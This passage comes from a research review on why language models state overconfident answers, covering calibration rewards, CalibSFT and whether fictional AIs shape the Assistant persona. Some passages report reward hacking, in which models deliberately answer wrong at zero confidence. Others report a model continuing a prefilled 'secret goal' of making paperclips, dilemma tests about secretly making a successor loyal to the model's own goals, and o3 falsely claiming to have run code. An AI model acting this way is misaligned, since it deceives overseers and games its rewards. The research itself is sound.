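Other rewards avoided most of that loss. Finlay and colleagues had their model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The reward compared the first number with the share of the model's sampled answers to that question that were right, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. The 30-billion-parameter model then had an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA and an accuracy of 58.0%. The model also used evidence from its reasoning when it gave the second number. On unfamiliar tasks, the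 7-billion-parameter model's second number was on average 5.0 points higher than its first for right answers and 3.6 points lower for wrong ones.

Lee and Lee instead added a penalty based on how confident the model was in its reasoning, which lowered ECE on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.16 and 0.19 in the three models they tested. They also tested a reward by Wu and colleagues that builds on Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule. In Qwen2.5-7B it did about as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.22 on unfamiliar tasks, but in Qwen3-8B it did worse, with an ECE of 0.31 compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

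### Rewards that make it pay to be wrong

A model can always become perfectly calibrated by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating zero confidence. That earns a reward of exactly 0 from the RLCR formula, which is less than the p² that an honest attempt earns on average. If the reward counts calibration more heavily, this can change. With a weight of k on the Brier term, an honest attempt earns

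p − k · p(1 − p)

For k = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever the chance of being right is below one half. A model with a 20% chance would earn −0.12 on average by trying and 0 by failing deliberately. If the reward is the Brier term alone, failing deliberately is never worse than trying.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on several sets of questions, including a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. In the table, c is the stated confidence, and questions are harder when more of the relevant paragraphs are missing.

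| Reward | If right | If wrong | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Models sometimes replied "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0. On questions the model would probably get wrong, this is close to the abstention that Kalai and colleagues want. But the behaviour could spread well beyond those questions. On one set of mathematics problems, the same reward drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, while ordinary RL reached 39% to 53%. On another set, the reward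 had hardly any effect.

Tan and colleagues also designed a range of rewards, some of which penalise the model less for overstating its chance of being right than for understating it by the same amount, while others do the reverse. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident model, a reward that penalised overstatement very lightly produced a slightly less overconfident one, and the RLCR reward produced a well-calibrated one. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B showed a similar trend, with one exception that the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because overconfidence changed gradually as the reward did.

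### Low numbers that training rarely samples

The best possible confidence under RLCR is the true chance of being right, but a model may not learn to state it. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that a model produces, and most tuned models start out stating a cluster of high numbers. Wang and colleagues showed how this slows learning. If a model states confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, a step of training changes the logit of that number in proportion to

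πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating cᵢ and J is the average expected reward over all the numbers the model might state.

Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.2, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.2 in the other 2%. The expected Brier scores are 0.72 for stating 0.95 and 0.16 for stating 0.2, and lower is better. But because the model seldom states 0.2, training raises the logit for 0.2 at a rate proportional to only 0.011. If the model stated each number half the time, that rate would be proportional to 0.14, about 13 times as large. In practice the problem is worse, because training uses small samples. In a group of eight responses, there is an 85% chance that none states 0.2.

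When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but the AUROC on the training questions didn't rise. The model mostly changed how often it gave each of a few favoured numbers, until its average confidence was about right. This is why its confidence fell so little on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems. Similarly, when Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, their model settled on a handful of values for the number it states before reasoning, and never recovered. They therefore trained that number alone first.

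Wang and colleagues' solution is CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 20% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1, so the average target is still 0.2. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

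The table shows average results on eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds. "Start" is the released version of Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 59.3% | 45.4% |
| Ordinary RL | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 64.2% | 43.9% |
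| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 58.5% | 46.4% |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 67.2% | 45.7% |

RLCR alone improved discrimination on these tests, so the starting cluster limits learning but doesn't block it completely. On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT alone calibrated the model better than RLCR did but made its confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. Combining the two gave the best results on every measure except accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, where CalibSFT alone was slightly better. CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC when used before four other reinforcement learning methods that reward calibration.

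SFT can reduce accuracy, however. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, an SFT warm-up on 500 examples before RLCR cut ECE on other tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. CalibSFT avoided such a loss, perhaps because its examples came from the model's own responses rather than from a different model.

### How much the reward can explain

The models in these experiments share a starting point and training questions, so differences between them are mostly due to the reward. A right-or-wrong reward pushes stated confidence towards 100%, and adding a suitable penalty for misplaced confidence lowers it, even with the same model, questions and algorithm. These experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that post-training can both cause and repair overconfidence than comparisons of released base and tuned models, which differ in many ways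 at once.

Ordinary RL explains only a small part of the high stated confidence in these results. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, whose accuracy and ECE on the six unfamiliar tests imply an average stated confidence of about 93%. Ordinary RL raised this to about 100%, while accuracy stayed near 54%. Most of the gap between confidence and accuracy therefore existed before RL, though a base model's pretraining data can include text that resembles an assistant's answers. Ordinary RL widened the gap by about 6 points, and the reward that scored the stated number roughly halved it.

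## What fictional machines could add

If most of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy exists before reinforcement learning, something earlier in training must cause it, and fiction is one candidate. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 tells an interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, the robot C-3PO puts the odds against flying safely through an asteroid field at 3,720 to 1. Stories like these might teach a language model to sound sure of itself, in four steps:

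1. Stories show machines that are never wrong or that quote exact odds.
2. In pretraining, the model learns that this is how an AI talks.
3. In post-training, it learns that the Assistant persona is an AI.
4. The Assistant therefore takes on the manner and states high confidence whether or not it is right.

No published study seems to have tested this chain from end to end, but several bear on single steps.

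### What imitation would change

The hypothesis makes different predictions for answer probabilities and for stated confidence. Suppose a base model is writing the lines of a computer that is never wrong, and for some question it gives A a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. The model has learned that the computer will be right and will sound certain, but this doesn't tell it which answer is right. It therefore writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and whichever it writes, it then gives a probability near 1 to a phrase such as "I am 100% certain".

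The answer probabilities here are still calibrated. But when the model picks A, it is right 60% of the time and states 100% confidence, which is 40 points too high. Imitating an infallible character could therefore inflate stated confidence, but there is no reason to expect it to sharpen the answer probabilities.

### Machines in the training text

Nobody seems to have counted how often machines in fiction speak with certainty, or how often they turn out to be wrong. HAL wrongly predicts that a part of the spaceship will fail, and C-3PO gives long odds against his ship getting through an asteroid field, which it does. A model that learned these plots could predict the machine's mistake as well as its certain tone.

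The amount of such text is also uncertain. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues built a filter to remove text about AI, including negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL. It flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. Fictional machines probably make up only part of that, since much of it is likely news, research and ordinary discussion, though the filter may have missed some friendly robots. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) argues that fiction is hugely overrepresented in the training data of open models such as Meta's LLaMA. But few novels contain a talking computer, so a corpus can include a lot of fiction and little about machines.

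Recent corpora also contain the output of real chatbots, so a model can learn how an AI talks without any fiction.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory that would connect the later steps. In this theory, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply. Because the model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, Marks, Lindsey and Olah expect it to draw on the AIs in its pretraining text. They name the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models.

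In one example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that sacrifices everything to make paperclips is a common example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, so they conclude that the model probably took it from AI characters in its pretraining text.

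The same inference doesn't work for confidence. A model's mention of paperclips is evidence that stories about AI influenced it, because hardly anything else would lead it to name them. High confidence has many other possible causes, such as reward models that score plain assertions higher, so finding it in an assistant is weak evidence of where it came from. The paperclip reply also followed a prompt that presupposed a secret goal, whereas models state high confidence without such a prompt.

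Other examples from Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant draws heavily on human characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. An Assistant modelled mainly on fictional computers would be unlikely to make these mistakes. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains.

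### Adding text about AIs to pretraining

Tice and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that text about AIs can shape an assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI. One version used their filter. Others received extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either harmful or good actions. All versions then went through the same SFT and DPO.

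The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often models chose the harmful action on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents covered, when the prompt told them they were an AI.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
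|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Harmful AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Harmful AIs added in midtraining only | 67% | 47% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good AIs added in midtraining only | 6% | 20% |

Adding good AIs throughout cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training narrowed this 36-point gap to 29 points, or to 22 when the prompt didn't mention an AI. Removing the ordinary text about AI also lowered the rate by 14 points, so even the text a corpus naturally contains has some influence.

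Stories about infallible machines probably do not have a similar effect on confidence. The synthetic documents were unusually numerous and targeted, with about 2,800 for each test question. Documents about good AIs also reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, so the models learned more than specific answers. But ordinary fiction has no comparable concentration of examples of how an AI should express certainty.

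In the same experiments, Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories in midtraining, and both worked much less well than the direct documents. One set consisted of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and the other of new stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. They suggest this was because many of the stories' tokens went to plot, scenery and other characters, and because the direct documents resembled the test more closely.

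The effects on personality were also weak. On a questionnaire covering five broad traits, such as extraversion, the base models barely differed. They differed more on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, but post-training removed most of that difference. Sounding sure is arguably more like a personality trait than a choice in a dilemma, so post-training might also remove a confident manner learned from stories. This is a guess, because Tice and colleagues measured harmful choices, personality and general ability but not calibration.

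After post-training, the models pretrained throughout on text about harmful AIs chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary models, 27% compared with 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. If the same is true of overconfidence, stories about overconfident machines could make it easier to correct.

### How the Assistant becomes an AI

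There is fairly direct evidence that post-training teaches the model that it is an AI. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked how Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters described themselves over the course of training. The stock phrasing that chatbots use to deny being conscious was almost absent from the pretraining corpora but common in the much smaller set of SFT dialogues. SFT made the models speak as an AI by default.

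In these small models, however, the AI identity was shallow. When Šekrst asked a tuned model to write its own diary, the model described a typical human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it produced AI-like entries in 12 of 25 attempts. Without the chat template, the models largely went back to describing themselves as their base versions did. Larger assistants go through much more post-training, so their identity as AIs may be more stable.

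### Which characters the Assistant resembles

Even if a model has learned that the Assistant is an AI, it may not model the Assistant on fictional AIs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three tuned models to answer questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded their internal activations. The main direction along which the roles' activations differed ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and hermits to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

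In Llama 3.3 70B, the robot role stood out on a different direction, which ran from idealists and evangelists to robots and mathematicians. The Assistant lay well inside this range, not near the robots. The roles most similar to the Assistant overall included the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant direction exists before post-training. They pushed the activations of two base models along it and had the models complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards helpful human occupations, such as therapist and consultant. They conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training adds the association with being an AI.

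This evidence counts against a strong influence from fictional robots but doesn't exclude a weak one. Lu and colleagues measured general resemblance between characters, not how sure each one sounds, so the Assistant could behave like a consultant in most respects and still have picked up one habit from robots. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, acknowledges that countless associations in the training data shape the Assistant's personality beyond developers' direct control.

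*Story Imprinting* (2026) directly tested whether stories change the Assistant by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of these, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after another character insulted them. The fine-tuned Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model fine-tuned only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

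Stories can therefore change how an assistant behaves even when few of them show the behaviour. But these stories had no machines in them, and the Assistant learned most from human characters who resembled it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different quirks, it mostly picked up those of the helpful ones. It also picked up more from characters at elite universities such as Yale than from otherwise identical characters elsewhere. The experiments didn't compare human characters with AI characters, and fine-tuning only on stories exposes a model to them much more intensively than pretraining does.

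These findings suggest another way persona selection could raise stated confidence. Consultants, reviewers and academics often sound sure of themselves in professional writing. If the Assistant takes its manner from them, it could sound overconfident even if its training text contained no robots.

### Who is speaking and how sure they sound

The last step of the hypothesis requires a model's stated confidence to depend on the character it is playing. Xu and colleagues found that it did when they assigned models the roles of expert and layman. Relative to accuracy, the models were more confident with no assigned role than as a layman, but less confident than as an expert. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o were also more confident with no role than as a randomly chosen person, while Claude 3 Sonnet was about equally confident in both cases.

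The role hardly affected accuracy in those tests, but *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that telling models to act as experts lowered their accuracy on MMLU in all four groups of subjects. An expert role could therefore increase overconfidence both by raising a model's stated confidence and by lowering its accuracy.

The tone of a prompt can have a similar effect even when the prompt assigns no role. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), adding attitude cues to the prompt consistently raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its relationship with their own probabilities. Asking the models to match their stated confidence to those probabilities didn't significantly change its level or that relationship. Stated confidence is evidently sensitive to tone, as the fiction hypothesis requires.

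However, Xu and colleagues tested only human roles, including people of different ages, races and genders. The nearest test of an AI label is in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), where models judged whether texts contained faulty reasoning. Each text was labelled as written by a person, an AI or both together. The label barely changed the models' confidence, except that Gemma was more confident about flawed texts labelled as AI-written than about those labelled as joint work. But the label described the author of the text, not the model judging it, so the experiment doesn't show how speaking as an AI affects a model's confidence.

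If a shared stereotype of AIs strongly influenced confidence, assistants that present themselves as AIs should tend to err in the same direction, but they don't always. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models guessed the author of a text and gave a confidence level. Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 43% on average and was right 5% of the time. A stereotype might still push every model slightly towards certainty, but differences in training or ability can evidently outweigh it.

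### How much room is left for fiction

Fictional machines can add the least to the explanation of overconfident answer probabilities. The training objectives already explain sharpening. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured a rise in ECE on MMLU, and most of it was present without the chat template. If larger models resemble those Šekrst studied, leaving out the template also removes most of the AI identity, so a stereotype of AIs is unlikely to have caused that rise.

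A bare prompt may not remove the Assistant completely, though. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide its next task, with heads for a probability problem it prefers and tails for a harmful request it dislikes. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model typically gave each about half the probability. Some of the Assistant's preferences can therefore affect text it isn't supposed to be writing. Imitating a confident speaker still doesn't explain why the probability of one particular answer rises.

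Fiction is at most a small source of the percentages that base models state. These percentages were already badly calibrated before post-training taught the model to present itself as an AI. Few of the percentages in pretraining text can come from fictional robots. Odds in fiction also often express how unlikely something is, as C-3PO's do, so a model that copied them literally would not learn to say "95% sure".

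The causes of the rise in stated confidence during post-training are harder to separate. The model now presents itself as an AI, so a stereotype of machines could play a part. The stereotype can't explain why overconfidence differed between training runs that were similar except for the reward, but it could have contributed to the high confidence those runs started with.

The stereotype that AIs are always right would most likely have an effect in the assistant's turn, where it could add to ownership bias. Self-consistency could produce the same bias, so we can't use the size of the bias to estimate how much fiction contributes.

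### Experiments that could settle it

A simple test would give a base model a short transcript in which a speaker answers a question and someone asks how sure the speaker is. Only the speaker's label would change, between a human expert, an AI system, a robot and a randomly chosen person. Researchers would record the probability the model assigns to each number from 0 to 100 as the reply and compare the averages across labels. Base models are sensitive to wording, so the test should use several prompts, as Tice and colleagues did when they averaged over eight formats.

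The important comparison is between the machines and the human expert. If the average stated confidence were 90% for the AI, 88% for the expert and 75% for the random person, the AI label would add only 2 points beyond expertise, and the fiction hypothesis would look weak. An AI average 10 or more points above the expert's would support it. Researchers should also measure the answer probabilities before the speaker replies, because imitation alone should not sharpen them.

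Running the same test on Pythia and OLMo 2 would help separate the influence of fiction from that of real chatbots. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, predates the spread of assistant transcripts, while OLMo 2's includes them. If the AI label raised stated confidence in both models, older text, including fiction, would be a plausible source. If it raised confidence only in OLMo 2, real chatbots would be the more likely source.

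Another test could use models that Tice and colleagues have already released, so it would need no new pretraining. One version was pretrained on the ordinary amount of text about AI, and another on data filtered to contain little of it. After post-training, both got 53% of MMLU questions right, so differences in accuracy would hardly distort a comparison of their ECEs. If text about AI raises stated confidence, the ordinary version should state higher confidence than the filtered one when the prompt describes it as an AI. But the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so a difference wouldn't show that fiction was responsible.

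Testing the effect of fiction alone would require adding stories to pretraining. One model would get stories about AIs that are always certain and right, and another would get stories about AIs whose confidence matches how often they are right. No single story can show calibration, so about 70% of the predictions these AIs make with 70% confidence would have to come true across the whole collection. A third model would get stories about infallible human experts, to check whether any effect depends on the character being a machine. A fourth would get no extra stories. Some models should also get plain descriptions of the same characters, because stories worked poorly in the earlier experiments.

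The extra text could go in at the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that 500 million synthetic tokens placed in the last billion tokens of pretraining changed their base models more than 5 billion spread over the whole run did. This would also avoid a full pretraining run for each version, which took them about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

Researchers would then give every model the same SFT, DPO and RLVR. At each stage they would measure accuracy, average stated confidence and the ECE of both stated confidence and answer probabilities. The hypothesis predicts that stories about infallible AIs will raise stated confidence more than stories about infallible people, and that some of the difference will remain after post-training. If the difference appears in the base models but disappears during post-training, stories about machines can't explain why finished assistants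 are overconfident.
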